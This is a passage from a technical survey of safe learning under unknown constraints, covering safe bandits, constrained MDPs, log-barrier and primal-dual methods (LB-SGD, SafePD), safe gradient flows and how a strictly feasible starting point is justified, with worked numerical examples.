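Suppose the best policy costs 0.5 and earns a reward of 1, and the confidence radius of its cost is 0.1. Its estimated cost can then be as high as 0.6, and its highest plausible cost as high as 0.7. If c₀ = 0.2, the learner can then give this policy a weight of only 0.6, by the table. A mixture with this weight may earn as little as 0.6, so the learner might prefer a worse policy and never learn that it is worse.

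Pacchiano and colleagues fix this by multiplying the radius of the reward by 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), which is about 7.7 for c₀ = 0.2. With the same 0.1 of uncertainty, the best policy's highest plausible reward is then at least 1 + 0.67, and the mixture's is at least 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, which is the best policy's true reward. For c₀ = 0.45 the multiplier is 41.

The larger radius makes the learner explore more, and so the margin enters the regret. Up to logarithms, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

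d√T/(τ − c₀).

For K arms (separate actions), the bound is of order √(KT)/(τ − c₀). In a simulation with four arms, lowering the limit τ towards the safe arm's cost c₀ increased the regret.

### How much of this cost is unavoidable

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that, with K arms, every algorithm has a regret of at least the larger of √((K − 1)T)/27 and 1/(6(τ − c₀)²) on some problem. The first term applies even without a constraint. The second comes from another pair of worlds that differ only in the cost of one arm, which is above the limit by twice the margin in one world and below it by the margin in the other.

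The learner has to pull that arm on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² times to tell the worlds apart, and each pull loses reward in the world where the arm's cost is too high. The constant 1/6 is too large, because the proof uses mean rewards as high as 4 while the theorem allows rewards only up to 1. Rescaling the rewards lowers the constant but doesn't change the dependence on the margin τ − c₀.

A small margin increases the lower bound by an amount that doesn't grow with T, but in the upper bound it multiplies a term that does. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that the regret bounds of all existing safe algorithms, including their own, have this multiplying factor, and that nobody knows whether it can be removed.

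### Measuring the cost of a known safe action

If the learner knows a safe action but not its cost, it can play the action until its estimate of the cost is good enough. Pacchiano and colleagues stop this warm start once the average observed cost is at least three confidence radii below the limit. They show that, with high probability, it lasts between 8 and 32 times log(1/δ)/(τ − c₀)² rounds, where τ is the limit, c₀ is the safe action's cost, δ = 1/T² and T is the total number of rounds. With T = 1,000,000, the warm start lasts between about 2,500 and 9,800 rounds if the margin τ − c₀ is 0.3, and between about 88,000 and 354,000 rounds if it is 0.05.

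The warm start breaks no constraint, because the learner plays an action known to be safe in each round. The learner loses reward by doing this, and if the margin is small, it can spend a third of its time on the baseline before trying anything else.

### When every single action must be safe

Mixing controls the average cost, so it doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds in any particular round. With w = 0.375, the learner still spends more than a third of the first rounds on an action that may cost 1. If the action is a vector, the learner can shrink it instead of mixing. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, give toxicity limits in clinical trials as an example of an uncertain constraint that must hold in every round.

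Suppose toxicity is proportional to the dose, the limit is 0.5, and the full dose could have a toxicity of 1. A zero dose is known to have a toxicity of 0. Giving the full dose to a random half of the patients keeps the average toxicity within the limit, but may harm those patients. Giving everyone half the dose gives the same average and keeps each patient within the limit.

Hutchinson and colleagues choose the most promising action among those that might be safe, then scale it back towards zero until its highest plausible cost is within the limit. The method's regret is of order d√T/b, where b is the cost limit and also the margin by which the zero action satisfies it. The action set must include every scaled-down version of each action, so the method could suit drug doses, which can be halved, but not a choice of whether to operate.

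A learner can also know a safe point without being given a baseline, as with the zero action. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, assume only a bound on the length of the unknown coefficient vector and use it to deduce a set of actions that must be safe. Their learner first plays random actions from this set, then gradually enlarges it. Because the first phase only explores, regret grows as T^(2/3) when the constraint is active at the best action. When the constraint is slack there and the learner knows by how much, regret grows as √T.

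### Sequential decisions under all three assumptions

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat the three assumptions in turn. They study CMDPs with several rewards, such as speed and energy use, and a stated preference among them. A constraint can limit either the expected cost at a single step, which is at most 1, or the expected total cost over an episode of H steps, which is at most H. The symbol c_max denotes whichever maximum applies. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs.

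**The safe policy and its costs are known.** In each episode the learner computes a candidate policy and chooses at random whether to run it or the safe policy. The probabilities follow the same formula as before. In the first episode, the candidate runs with probability (τ − γ)/(c_max − γ), where γ is the safe policy's cost and τ is the limit. This is again 0.375 for γ = 0.2, τ = 0.5 and c_max = 1. With high probability, the violation is zero in every episode.

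This guarantee again holds only on average over the coin toss, so an episode that runs the candidate can still have an expected cost above the limit.

The candidate has to satisfy the constraints only under the most favourable plausible costs, so this requirement never rules out the best safe policy. After T episodes, the gap between the resulting policy and the best safe policy is at most of order (c_max/(τ − γ))²/√T, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. Cutting the margin τ − γ from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies this bound by 36, and restoring the original bound would take 36² = 1,296 times as many episodes.

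If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it runs the policy until it has estimated them, as in the warm start above. This takes at most on the order of (c_max/ν)² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where ν is the policy's margin. Li and colleagues then use an upper estimate of the cost that is at most halfway between the true cost and the limit. In the example, the estimate is at most 0.35, so the candidate's first weight is at least 0.15/0.65 = 0.23 instead of 0.375. The violation is still zero throughout.

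If we assume only that a strictly safe policy exists, the learner has to find one, and it may violate the constraints during the search. One procedure chooses policies to lower a weighted average of the constraint values, while another shifts the weights towards the constraints with the least slack. The search ends when the accumulated slack on every constraint is too large to be due to chance.

The learner then mixes all the policies it tried. With high probability, this mixture satisfies every constraint with at least half the largest available margin, ζ. From then on, the mixture serves as the known safe policy, and the violation is zero.

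The violation during the search adds up to at most c_max per episode. With S states, A actions and n constraints, the search takes at most on the order of

(H⁴S²A + n·c_max²)/ζ²

episodes, up to logarithms. Li and colleagues call the total violation constant because it doesn't grow with the number of episodes that follow. It can still be large. With 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a margin of 1, the formula gives 5 million episodes before constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual search could be much shorter. If no strictly safe policy exists, the stopping test should never succeed, and the learner would go on violating the constraints.

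| What the learner knows | What it does first | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its costs | Mixes from the first episode | None |
| A strictly safe policy only | Runs that policy to estimate its costs | None |
| That a strictly safe policy exists | Searches for one | At most c_max per episode of the search |

All three guarantees hold with high probability, and also hold for a version of the method that explores without knowing which objectives people will care about. In each case, Li and colleagues define the final policy using the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. The learner can get the same expected reward and cost without those probabilities by picking one of the executed policies at random.

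A search that concentrates the violations at the start can be useful in practice because the learner could run it in a simulator. The policy it finds would be strictly safe in the simulator, but it would be strictly safe in reality only if the simulator's errors are smaller than the margin.

### Large state spaces

The methods of Li and colleagues need a table of every state and action. Kitamura and colleagues study problems with too many states for such a table, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. They limit one expected total per episode, which they compare to a drone's battery, where brief high consumption is fine as long as the battery doesn't run out. The learner knows a safe policy and its margin ξ.

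A safe action with a known constraint value always passes a pessimistic test. In this setting, however, the learner estimates the safe policy's constraint total from data, and early on the pessimistic estimate can rule out even a policy known to be safe, which may leave no admissible policy.

Kitamura and colleagues let the learner run the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy is too uncertain. In the simpler bandit version, this means whenever the confidence radius is more than half the margin ξ. The pessimistic estimate is off by at most two radii, so once the radius is at most ξ/2, the error is at most ξ and the safe policy passes the test. With a margin of 0.3, the radius has to fall to 0.15.

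In the full version, a multiplier λ sets the policy's weight on the constraint relative to reward. The algorithm first tries a very large λ, and if the resulting policy fails the pessimistic test, it runs the safe policy. Otherwise it uses λ = 0 if that passes, and if not, it searches by bisection for a small λ that passes. Over K episodes of H steps, it runs the safe policy at most on the order of (d³H⁴/ξ²) log K times. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, plus a term of order 1/ξ² that depends on K only through logarithms.

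The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The learner never has to choose at random between a safe policy and one that may be unsafe, because mixtures appear only in the proof. With high probability, each episode's policy therefore meets the limit in expectation.

### How often a safe baseline is available

Li and colleagues defend the assumption of a known policy by saying one is "often available" in practice. Their example is a rule-based driving controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits. The defence works best when the constraint limits something that can be turned off. A zero dose of a drug causes no toxicity, and a machine that isn't running doesn't overheat. In both cases, the learner knows the safe point and its constraint value in advance.

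The driving controller is a harder case. Its designers know that it is cautious, but that doesn't tell them its collision rate. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 trips and the controller has one in 20,000, so its margin is 0.00005. The stopping rule of Li and colleagues would need tens of billions of trips to confirm this margin. A test designed for rare events would need far fewer, but the controller has only about five collisions in 100,000 trips, so any test would need on the order of 100,000 trips. Records from a controller already in use could supply them if conditions have stayed the same, since a controller tested on dry roads may have no margin on ice.

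Sometimes the baseline has no margin by definition. A company might require a new policy to be at least as good for a protected group as the current one, which the current policy satisfies exactly. If the company requires an improvement, as the relative version of Latham and Moharrami's constraint would, the current policy isn't feasible.

Opposing constraints can also prevent the obvious baseline from being strictly feasible. A language model that refuses every request will satisfy a limit on harmful answers but not a minimum standard of helpfulness. A zero dose meets the toxicity limit in a trial but not a requirement that patients do at least as well as under standard care. Standard care may then be the natural baseline, but it satisfies that requirement only with equality, so it is not strictly feasible.

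## Gradient methods that never leave the feasible set

A learner that knows a strictly feasible point must move away from it to find a better one. The safe bandit and CMDP methods in the previous section did this by mixing policies or shrinking actions, and they relied on rewards and costs having a simple structure. If the constraint is a nonlinear function of many variables, such as the settings of a machine or the weights of a neural network, the learner can take a series of small steps instead. Each step must be too short to reach the boundary, and the slack at the current point determines the maximum length.

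### The safe ball

A function g is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If g(x) = −α, then every point y within a distance of α/L satisfies

g(y) ≤ −α + L·(α/L) = 0.

These points form the safe ball around x. Suppose the machine with the 80 °C limit has one dial, runs at 74 °C, and changes temperature by at most 2 °C per notch. Every setting within 3 notches is then feasible. Moving half that far leaves at least 3 °C of slack, so the learner can take another step.

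If the learner knows only α and L, it cannot guarantee that any point outside the ball is safe, because the function −α + L‖y − x‖ is consistent with both values and positive everywhere outside the ball. If the starting point has zero slack, the ball has radius zero and the learner cannot safely take a first step. When measurements are noisy, the learner has to use the smallest plausible slack. With a confidence radius of 2 °C, the slack could be as little as 4 °C, and the ball shrinks to 2 notches.

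A learner that knew the exact gradient could move off the boundary. At x = 1 the constraint x² − 1 ≤ 0 has slope 2, so a small step to the left is feasible. But a learner that estimates slopes from values has to measure the constraint at nearby points before it knows which of them are feasible.

The safe ball is often too small because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the feasible set. For x² − 1 ≤ 0 the slope reaches 2 at the ends, so the ball around 0 has radius ½, although the nearest boundary is 1 away. A smoothness constant M, which limits how fast the slope changes with distance, gives a better estimate when the learner also knows the slope at x:

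g(y) ≤ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(y − x) + (M/2)‖y − x‖².

Here M = 2, and at x = 0 the bound is y² − 1, which is exactly g(y).

### The logarithmic barrier

Short steps keep the learner safe, but it can still stall at a suboptimal point if it moves in the wrong direction. If it always follows the negative gradient of the objective and uses at most half its slack in each step, its steps shrink as it approaches a constraint boundary that slants across its path. It then converges to a point on that boundary, even if moving along the boundary would improve the objective.

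A barrier method changes the objective so that the learner turns before it reaches the wall. The logarithmic barrier function is

B(x) = f(x) − η log(−g_1(x)) − … − η log(−g_m(x)),

where η > 0 is the barrier weight. Each added term grows without limit as its constraint approaches the boundary. The gradient is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + (η/(−g_1(x))) ∇g_1(x) + … + (η/(−g_m(x))) ∇g_m(x).

The barrier gradient ∇B(x) is the gradient of the Lagrangian at x with multipliers λ_i = η/(−g_i(x)). Every strictly feasible point therefore has implied multipliers, which are large for constraints that are nearly active. Each product λ_i·(−g_i(x)) equals η, whereas the KKT conditions require 0. If η and ∇B(x) are both small, x nearly satisfies all four KKT conditions.

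The problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 1 has the solution x = −1 with multiplier 0.5. The barrier function is x − η log(1 − x²). Its slope is zero where 1 − x² + 2ηx = 0, which gives x = η − √(1 + η²).

| Barrier weight η | Minimiser of B | Slack there | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.414 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.905 | 0.181 | 0.553 |
| 0.01 | −0.990 | 0.0198 | 0.505 |

For a convex problem, the objective at the barrier's minimiser is at most mη above the optimum p*. This is because the minimiser also minimises the Lagrangian at its implied multipliers, so the dual value there is f(x) − mη, which is at most p* by weak duality. With η = 0.1, the dual value is −1.005 and the optimum is −1.

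### LB-SGD

Usmanova and colleagues turn this idea into a method for learned constraints. They call it LB-SGD because it applies stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy estimates of the slope, to a log barrier. They make four assumptions:

- The feasible set has a bounded diameter R.
- The objective and the constraints are Lipschitz and smooth, and the learner knows upper bounds L and M on the two constants.
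- The learner knows a starting point x_0 that satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least β > 0.
- Near the boundary, some direction decreases all the nearly active constraints at once.

The last assumption extends MFCQ, which concerns only constraints that are exactly active. The extended version requires constants l > 0 and ρ ≤ β/2 such that every feasible point has a unit direction along which all constraint functions with a slack of at most ρ decrease at a rate of at least l.

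At each step the learner measures the values and gradients of the objective and all the constraints n times at the current point, and averages the results. It then does the following:

1. It puts the averages into the formula for ∇B. This gives an estimated barrier gradient, v.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound α_i on the slack of each constraint, and an upper confidence bound θ_i on how steeply the constraint changes along the direction of v.
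3. It moves against v by a distance of at most α_i/(2θ_i + √(α_i M)) for every i.

The smoothness bound shows that a step of this length uses at most half of each constraint's slack. In the example with x² ≤ 1, a learner at 0 that moves left has α = 1 and θ = 0, so it can go as far as −0.707, where the slack is ½. The safe ball allows a move of only 0.25 for the same guarantee. From −0.707 the rule allows a further 0.13, to −0.838, where the slack is 0.30. An earlier version of the method, in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019), took its step size from the safe ball.

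A second limit on the step concerns progress, not safety. The slope of the barrier function changes very quickly near the boundary, and a step that is too long can overshoot the minimum. LB-SGD therefore moves by at most v/M_B, where M_B is an estimate of how fast the barrier's slope can change along the step:

M_B = M + 10η·(sum of M/α_i) + 8η·(sum of θ_i²/α_i²).

At the barrier minimiser in the example, the last term equals 8/η. The largest allowed multiple of v is about 0.011 for η = 0.1 and 0.0012 for η = 0.01. (M is 0 for the objective here, because x has a constant slope.)

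Every step is safe as long as all the confidence bounds hold. The learner sets each bound's failure probability low enough that the chance of any bound failing, over all T steps and m constraints, is at most a chosen δ. For a convex problem, the method returns an average of the points it visited, weighted by step size. Otherwise, it returns the point with the smallest estimated barrier gradient.

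### Why the iterates keep their distance

LB-SGD needs more than safety to converge. If the slack halved at every step, the learner would stay safe, but its step sizes would shrink towards zero and it would stop wherever it happened to be. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the slack of every constraint stays above a fixed multiple of η, which prevents this.

The proof compares two parts of the barrier gradient, one from the constraints with a slack of at most η and the other from the objective and the remaining constraints. Each remaining constraint has a weight η/(−g_i(x)) of less than 1, so the second part has length at most L(2m + 1), even with measurement errors. The constraints in the first part have larger weights, and the extended MFCQ prevents their gradients from cancelling each other, because all of them have a component of at least l along the same direction.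 The first part therefore has length at least ηl divided by the smallest slack.

Once the smallest slack falls below ηl/(L(2m + 1)), the nearly active constraints outweigh everything else, and the next step cannot reduce the product of their slacks. With one constraint, that step cannot reduce the slack itself. No step can more than halve the slack, so a single step cannot take it far below the threshold.

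With several constraints the argument controls only the product, so one slack can shrink while others grow. The guaranteed slack is therefore much smaller:

½·(l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m · η.

In the example, if the learner starts at 0 and sets ρ = ½, then l is about 1.41 and L = 2. For η = 0.1, the guaranteed slack is about 0.003, compared with 0.18 at the barrier's minimiser. For a four-dimensional box with eight constraints and l/L = ½, the guaranteed slack is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times η, which is still a valid bound but too small to be useful.

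For convex problems the margin at x_0 is enough to imply the extended MFCQ, by the same convexity inequality that derives ordinary MFCQ from Slater's condition. If g_i(x) ≥ −ρ and g_i(x_0) ≤ −β, then

∇g_i(x)·(x − x_0) ≥ g_i(x) − g_i(x_0) ≥ β − ρ.

The distance from x_0 to x is at most R, so every nearly active constraint rises at a rate of at least (β − ρ)/R in the direction away from x_0. Setting ρ = β/2 gives l = β/(2R). A larger margin guarantees steeper constraints at the boundary, which makes the boundary easier to locate and avoid.

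Non-convex constraints need the separate assumption because a margin at x_0 implies nothing about distant parts of the feasible set. In a narrow passage between two obstacles, for example, both constraints can be nearly active with their gradients pointing in opposite directions, so moving away from one obstacle means moving towards the other.

The constraint can also be too flat at the boundary, as in the earlier problem of minimising −x subject to x³ ≤ 0. The barrier function is smallest at x = −3η, where the slack is 27η³ instead of a multiple of η. The implied multiplier is 1/(27η²), which is 3.7 for η = 0.1 and 370 for η = 0.01. As η shrinks, the minimiser still approaches the right answer, but the multipliers grow without limit and the measurements needed near the boundary become far more demanding.

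### The cost of noise near the boundary

The barrier gradient divides by the measured slack, so an error in the slack distorts the gradient more when the slack is small. In the example with η = 0.1, the barrier minimiser has a slack of 0.181. If the learner measures it as 0.161, it overestimates the constraint's term in the gradient by 12%. With η = 0.01 the slack is 0.0198, and the same error of 0.02 could make it appear negative. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replace any measured slack below a small positive threshold with the threshold itself, to keep the gradient estimate from becoming too large.

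An error of s in the slack changes the barrier gradient by about ηLs/α², where α is the true slack. When α is of order η, the change is of order s/η. The learner needs the gradient to within about η, so s has to be of order η². Averaging n measurements reduces the error only by a factor of √n, so n has to be of order 1/η⁴.

Suppose each measurement of the constraint has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that at the barrier minimiser we want the standard error of the push to be η:

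- For η = 0.1, the slack has to be accurate to 10%, or 0.018. This takes about 31 measurements.
- For η = 0.01, it has to be accurate to 1%, or 0.0002. This takes about 255,000 measurements.

The total number of measurements also depends on the number of steps. The step size and the barrier gradient are both at least of order η until the method stops, so each step lowers the barrier function by at least order η³. The barrier function can fall only by a limited amount, so a non-convex problem takes on the order of 1/η³ steps. Convexity reduces this to 1/η². The final error ε is proportional to η, apart from a logarithmic factor in the convex case. The total is therefore of order ε⁻⁷ for non-convex problems, where ε measures the violation of the KKT conditions, and ε⁻⁶ for convex problems, where ε measures the loss in objective value. For strongly convex problems, whose curvature is bounded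 away from zero, lowering η in stages reduces the total to order ε⁻⁵.

If the learner can measure only values, it estimates each gradient from differences between the current point and random points on a small sphere around it. The sphere has to lie within the region known to be feasible, so its radius is of order η. In d dimensions, estimating gradients this way multiplies the totals by d². Usmanova and colleagues compare the convex total, d²/ε⁶, with the d²/ε³ that a method by Bach and Perchet needs when the constraints are known. They attribute the difference, a factor of 1,000 at ε = 0.1 before constants, to the safety requirement, but they know of no proof that every safe method must need this many more measurements.

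The margin affects the totals through l. In a convex problem with one constraint and η fixed, halving the margin also halves the guaranteed slack. The number of measurements per step grows as the inverse fourth power of this slack and the number of steps as its inverse square, so the bound on the total rises by a factor of about 64. The accuracy of the final answer depends only logarithmically on the margin.

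### Experiments with LB-SGD

Before LB-SGD, the usual approach to safe learning was Bayesian optimisation. Its best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the measurements. The model gives a confidence interval for the constraint at every point, and SafeOpt tries only points whose whole interval is within the limit. It starts from a known safe point and gradually enlarges the region it can certify as safe. Because it models the whole function, it can find a global optimum of a non-convex problem, whereas LB-SGD may stop at a local one. However, the user has to choose a suitable kernel (an assumption about how smooth the function is), the number of measurements can grow exponentially with the dimension, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Usmanova and Levy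 put the practical limits of such methods at about 15 dimensions and 200 measurements.

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and with LineBO, which runs SafeOpt along one line at a time. They used SafeOpt itself in two dimensions and a faster heuristic version in three and four. Each result is an average over 10 runs:

- Minimising a quadratic function over a box whose sides were unknown, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.001. In four dimensions LB-SGD needed noticeably fewer measurements than either rival. It ran in 0.8 seconds, compared with 41 for LineBO and 213 for SafeOpt.
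- Minimising the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-convex test, within two overlapping balls. In four dimensions LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO. The times were 0.3, 63 and 13 seconds respectively.
- Minimising a bowl-shaped function over an ellipsoid in up to 20 dimensions, against LineBO only. LB-SGD did better when the optimum was on the boundary. In 20 dimensions it took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038.

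LineBO had trouble in the last test because it picks its lines without regard to the constraint. Near the boundary, few directions are both safe and useful, and their share shrinks as the learner gets closer to the solution and as the dimension grows. LineBO worked well again with a larger ellipsoid that had the optimum well inside it.

These tests provide little evidence about the theoretical guarantees. In the four-dimensional box, LB-SGD took only two measurements per step, but the theory requires a number proportional to the inverse fourth power of the guaranteed slack, which is near 10⁻¹⁸. LB-SGD still worked because the noise was tiny and the theory allows for much worse cases than this one.

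The largest test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The robot sees only images from its own viewpoint. The researchers combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, which learns a model of the environment from those images and trains a policy inside it. The policy had about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe starting point, they first trained it on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area. Before training it further with a smaller goal, they confirmed that it already met the cost limit on that harder task.

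The experiments used three types of robot, with five random seeds each. After the switch, LB-SGD kept meeting the cost limit. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier as a primal-dual loop does, had to relearn its multiplier, and its costs rose quickly above the limit with every robot. LB-SGD's final reward was slightly lower, because staying safe limited its exploration. The guarantees do not cover this experiment, since the learner took its estimates from a learned model whose errors do not average out to zero.

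### Lowering a multiplier from above

LB-SGD needs many measurements because it divides by the measured slack. The gradient of the Lagrangian, ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x), involves no such division, but the ordinary primal-dual loop raises λ only after violations. Usmanova and Levy's method, SafePD, instead starts with a multiplier that is too large and lowers it carefully, without ever going below the optimal one. They designed it for a single constraint.

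Let x(λ) be the point that minimises the Lagrangian at the price λ. For a strongly convex objective and a convex constraint, g(x(λ)) falls or stays the same as λ rises, and x(λ) is feasible whenever λ is at least the optimal λ*. In the earlier example of minimising x² + 1 subject to (x − 3)(x − 4) ≤ 0, x(λ) = 3.5λ/(1 + λ) and λ* = 6:

| λ | x(λ) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3.43 | Yes |
| 13 | 3.25 | Yes |
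| 6 | 3 | Yes, with no slack |
| 2 | 2.33 | No |

The learner first has to get from its starting point x_0 to x(λ) without leaving the feasible set. Suppose x_0 has margin ν and the learner uses a descent method, which lowers the Lagrangian at every step. Every point x that it visits then satisfies f(x) + λg(x) ≤ f(x_0) − λν, and so

g(x) ≤ (f(x_0) − f(x))/λ − ν.

If λ is at least (f(x_0) − min f)/ν, where min f is the unconstrained minimum, the right-hand side cannot be positive. This ratio is the bound on the multipliers with min f in place of p*. In the example, x_0 = 3.5 has a margin of 0.25, so λ = (13.25 − 1)/0.25 = 49 is enough. A learner that knew the optimal value of 10 could start from λ = (13.25 − 10)/0.25 = 13.

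After that, the learner repeats two steps:

1. It measures the slack at its current point and lowers λ by an amount proportional to it.
2. It moves to the new x(λ), staying inside the safe ball around its current point.

Strong convexity limits how far x(λ) can move when λ changes. The learner reduces λ by a small enough amount that the new x(λ) always lies inside the safe ball and is therefore feasible. Its feasibility also shows that λ has not fallen below λ*. The learner knows the ball, so it can use any standard method for a known constraint inside it.

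SafePD can take many rounds. In the example, μ = 2 is the curvature of the objective and L = 1 is the steepest slope of the constraint on the feasible set. The rule lowers λ by μ/(8L²) = 0.25 times the slack. The slack is at most 0.25, so λ falls by at most 0.0625 per round, and getting from 49 to 6 takes at least 688 rounds. Starting from 13 instead of 49 would take at least 112. In Usmanova and Levy's bound, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the margin.

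But each round needs far fewer measurements than a step of LB-SGD. The estimate of the slack only has to be accurate to within a fraction of the slack's current size. That size is of order ε at the end, so about ε⁻² measurements per round are enough. The table gives total measurements, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner can measure gradients as well as values.

| Problem | LB-SGD | SafePD, one constraint | SafePD, several constraints |
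|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | ε⁻⁵ | ε⁻² | ε⁻³ |
| Convex | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁵ |
| Non-convex | ε⁻⁷ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁷ |

With one constraint and ε = 0.1, the improvement is a factor of 1,000 in the strongly convex case, 100 in the convex case and 10 in the non-convex case, ignoring constants. For problems that are convex but not strongly convex, Usmanova and Levy add a small quadratic term to the objective to make it strongly convex. For non-convex problems, they solve a sequence of such modified problems and need the constraint's gradient to stay away from zero near the boundary, which is the extended MFCQ for one constraint.

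With several constraints, a larger multiplier is no longer always safer. If x has to lie between 0 and 1, a very large multiplier on x ≤ 1 pushes x below 0 and breaks the other constraint. Usmanova and Levy therefore replace the constraints with a single one, a smooth approximation of their maximum. A closer approximation curves more sharply where two constraints meet, which adds a factor of 1/ε to the complexity. In the non-convex case, this factor cancels the method's advantage over LB-SGD.

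The experiments compared SafePD's strongly convex method with LB-SGD on a two-dimensional problem, with 10 runs per setting. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SafePD converged faster and varied less from run to run. With noise of 0.01 it had no clear advantage, as expected, since its main benefit is handling noise better.

### Linear constraints and continuous motion

Linear constraints are easier to learn because their slopes are the same everywhere, so a measurement near the current point helps locate the whole boundary. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, use this in a safe version of the Frank-Wolfe method, which minimises a convex function by repeatedly moving part of the way towards a corner of the feasible set. At each step the learner measures the constraints at points around its current position, fits them by linear regression,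 and finds the best corner of the estimated feasible set. In step t, counting from 0, it moves 1/(t + 2) of the way there.

The fraction matters because the estimated corner may be slightly outside the true feasible set. If the estimates were exact, the slack after t steps would be at least 1/(t + 1) of the starting slack. The confidence radius has to shrink at the same rate, so the number of measurements grows with t² and with the inverse square of the starting margin. If the learner knows the gradient of the objective exactly, reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε steps and d³/ε² constraint measurements, up to logarithms. For curved constraints, the number of measurements LB-SGD needs grows with a much higher power of 1/ε.

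In one simulation, the safe Frank-Wolfe method and an alternative each had 5,500 measurements and 15 optimisation steps. The alternative took all its measurements near the starting point, then optimised over the set it could certify as feasible. The safe Frank-Wolfe method came closer to the optimum because it took measurements along its path, which gave better estimates of the constraints.

The safe gradient flow treats optimisation as continuous motion and limits the velocity instead of the step length. Allibhoy and Cortés published it in 2024. At each moment the point moves with the velocity closest to −∇f(x) for which no constraint rises faster than k times its current slack:

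∇g_i(x)·(velocity) ≤ −k g_i(x) for every i.

The slack can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero if it starts above zero. For the problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 1, take k = 1. The point moves left at its full speed of 1 until it reaches x = −0.414. At x = −0.9, the slack is 0.19 and x² rises by 1.8 per unit of distance, so the speed is at most 0.19/1.8, or about 0.11.

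In a convex problem, Slater's condition ensures that some velocity always meets these limits. If x̃ is strictly feasible, the velocity k(x̃ − x) satisfies all of them strictly, by the convexity inequality. This holds even when x is on the boundary, so the flow can start there.

Gao and Martínez (2026), in *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow*, add momentum by limiting the acceleration instead of the velocity. They prove that, with suitable settings, the constraints do not reduce the exponential convergence rate. The rate depends on 1/√κ, where κ is the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest, compared with 1/κ for an ordinary gradient flow. In a two-dimensional example with κ = 100, starting on the boundary, the accelerated flow stayed feasible throughout and converged faster than the original.

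Both flows assume exact knowledge of the constraints and their gradients at every moment. A learner with noisy measurements would have to replace the slack and the gradient with cautious estimates, and on the boundary no estimate can confirm any slack. A computer also has to move in finite steps. A curved constraint can exceed its limit during a step even if the velocity was allowed at the start, so the step again has to be short compared with the slack.

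## How the assumption is justified when constraints come from data

Almost every guarantee so far depends on a strictly feasible point, and many also require a value for its margin. When the constraint is learned, researchers can't confirm either by evaluating a formula at a point, and the estimation error may exceed the margin. They therefore use other grounds to argue that a strictly feasible point exists, ranging from general knowledge of the task to a calculation from the data.

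### Prior knowledge of a cautious policy

Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition "mild in practice" because people usually know a policy that meets the constraint with some margin. This argument is sufficient for a machine that can be switched off. In other cases it shows that a margin exists but not its size, which many algorithms require.

In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) keep the multiplier between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ), where γ is the discount factor and ξ is a margin that some policy achieves. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the true margin is 0.2. Then the interval should extend to 100. If the designers believe the margin is 2, they stop the interval at 10. The optimal multiplier may be larger than that, and then the policy can go on violating the constraint however long training lasts. If they believe the margin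 is 0.02, the interval extends to 1,000. The longer interval is safe but slows training, because the number of rounds the primal-dual loop needs grows with the square of the interval's length, so a designer who is unsure of the margin should guess low.

### Safe options that exist by design

Sometimes a problem's design guarantees a strictly feasible option. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better. A judge can reply at once or reason at length first. Reasoning helps most with mathematics and coding, but on the study's datasets it used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The researchers train a router that chooses a mode for each question to maximise accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget C, where a quick reply costs 1.

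A router that always chooses the quick reply has an average cost of exactly 1, so it satisfies the constraint with a margin of C − 1 for any budget C above 1. If C = 2 and the quick judge is right 80% of the time, the multiplier is at most (1 − 0.8)/(2 − 1) = 0.2, because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

This margin requires no estimation and stays the same if the questions change, because a quick reply counts as 1 against the budget on every question. This is useful because the researchers require the budget to hold for every mix of questions within a set distance of the training mix. With a budget in tokens, the margin would depend on the questions. If quick replies average 300 tokens on the training questions and 600 on a harder mix, a limit of 500 leaves a margin of 200 in training and none on the harder mix.

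The same construction gives no strictly feasible point at C = 1, where the margin is zero, and it would not work for a different constraint, such as a minimum accuracy.

### Carrying a margin between the true and estimated problems

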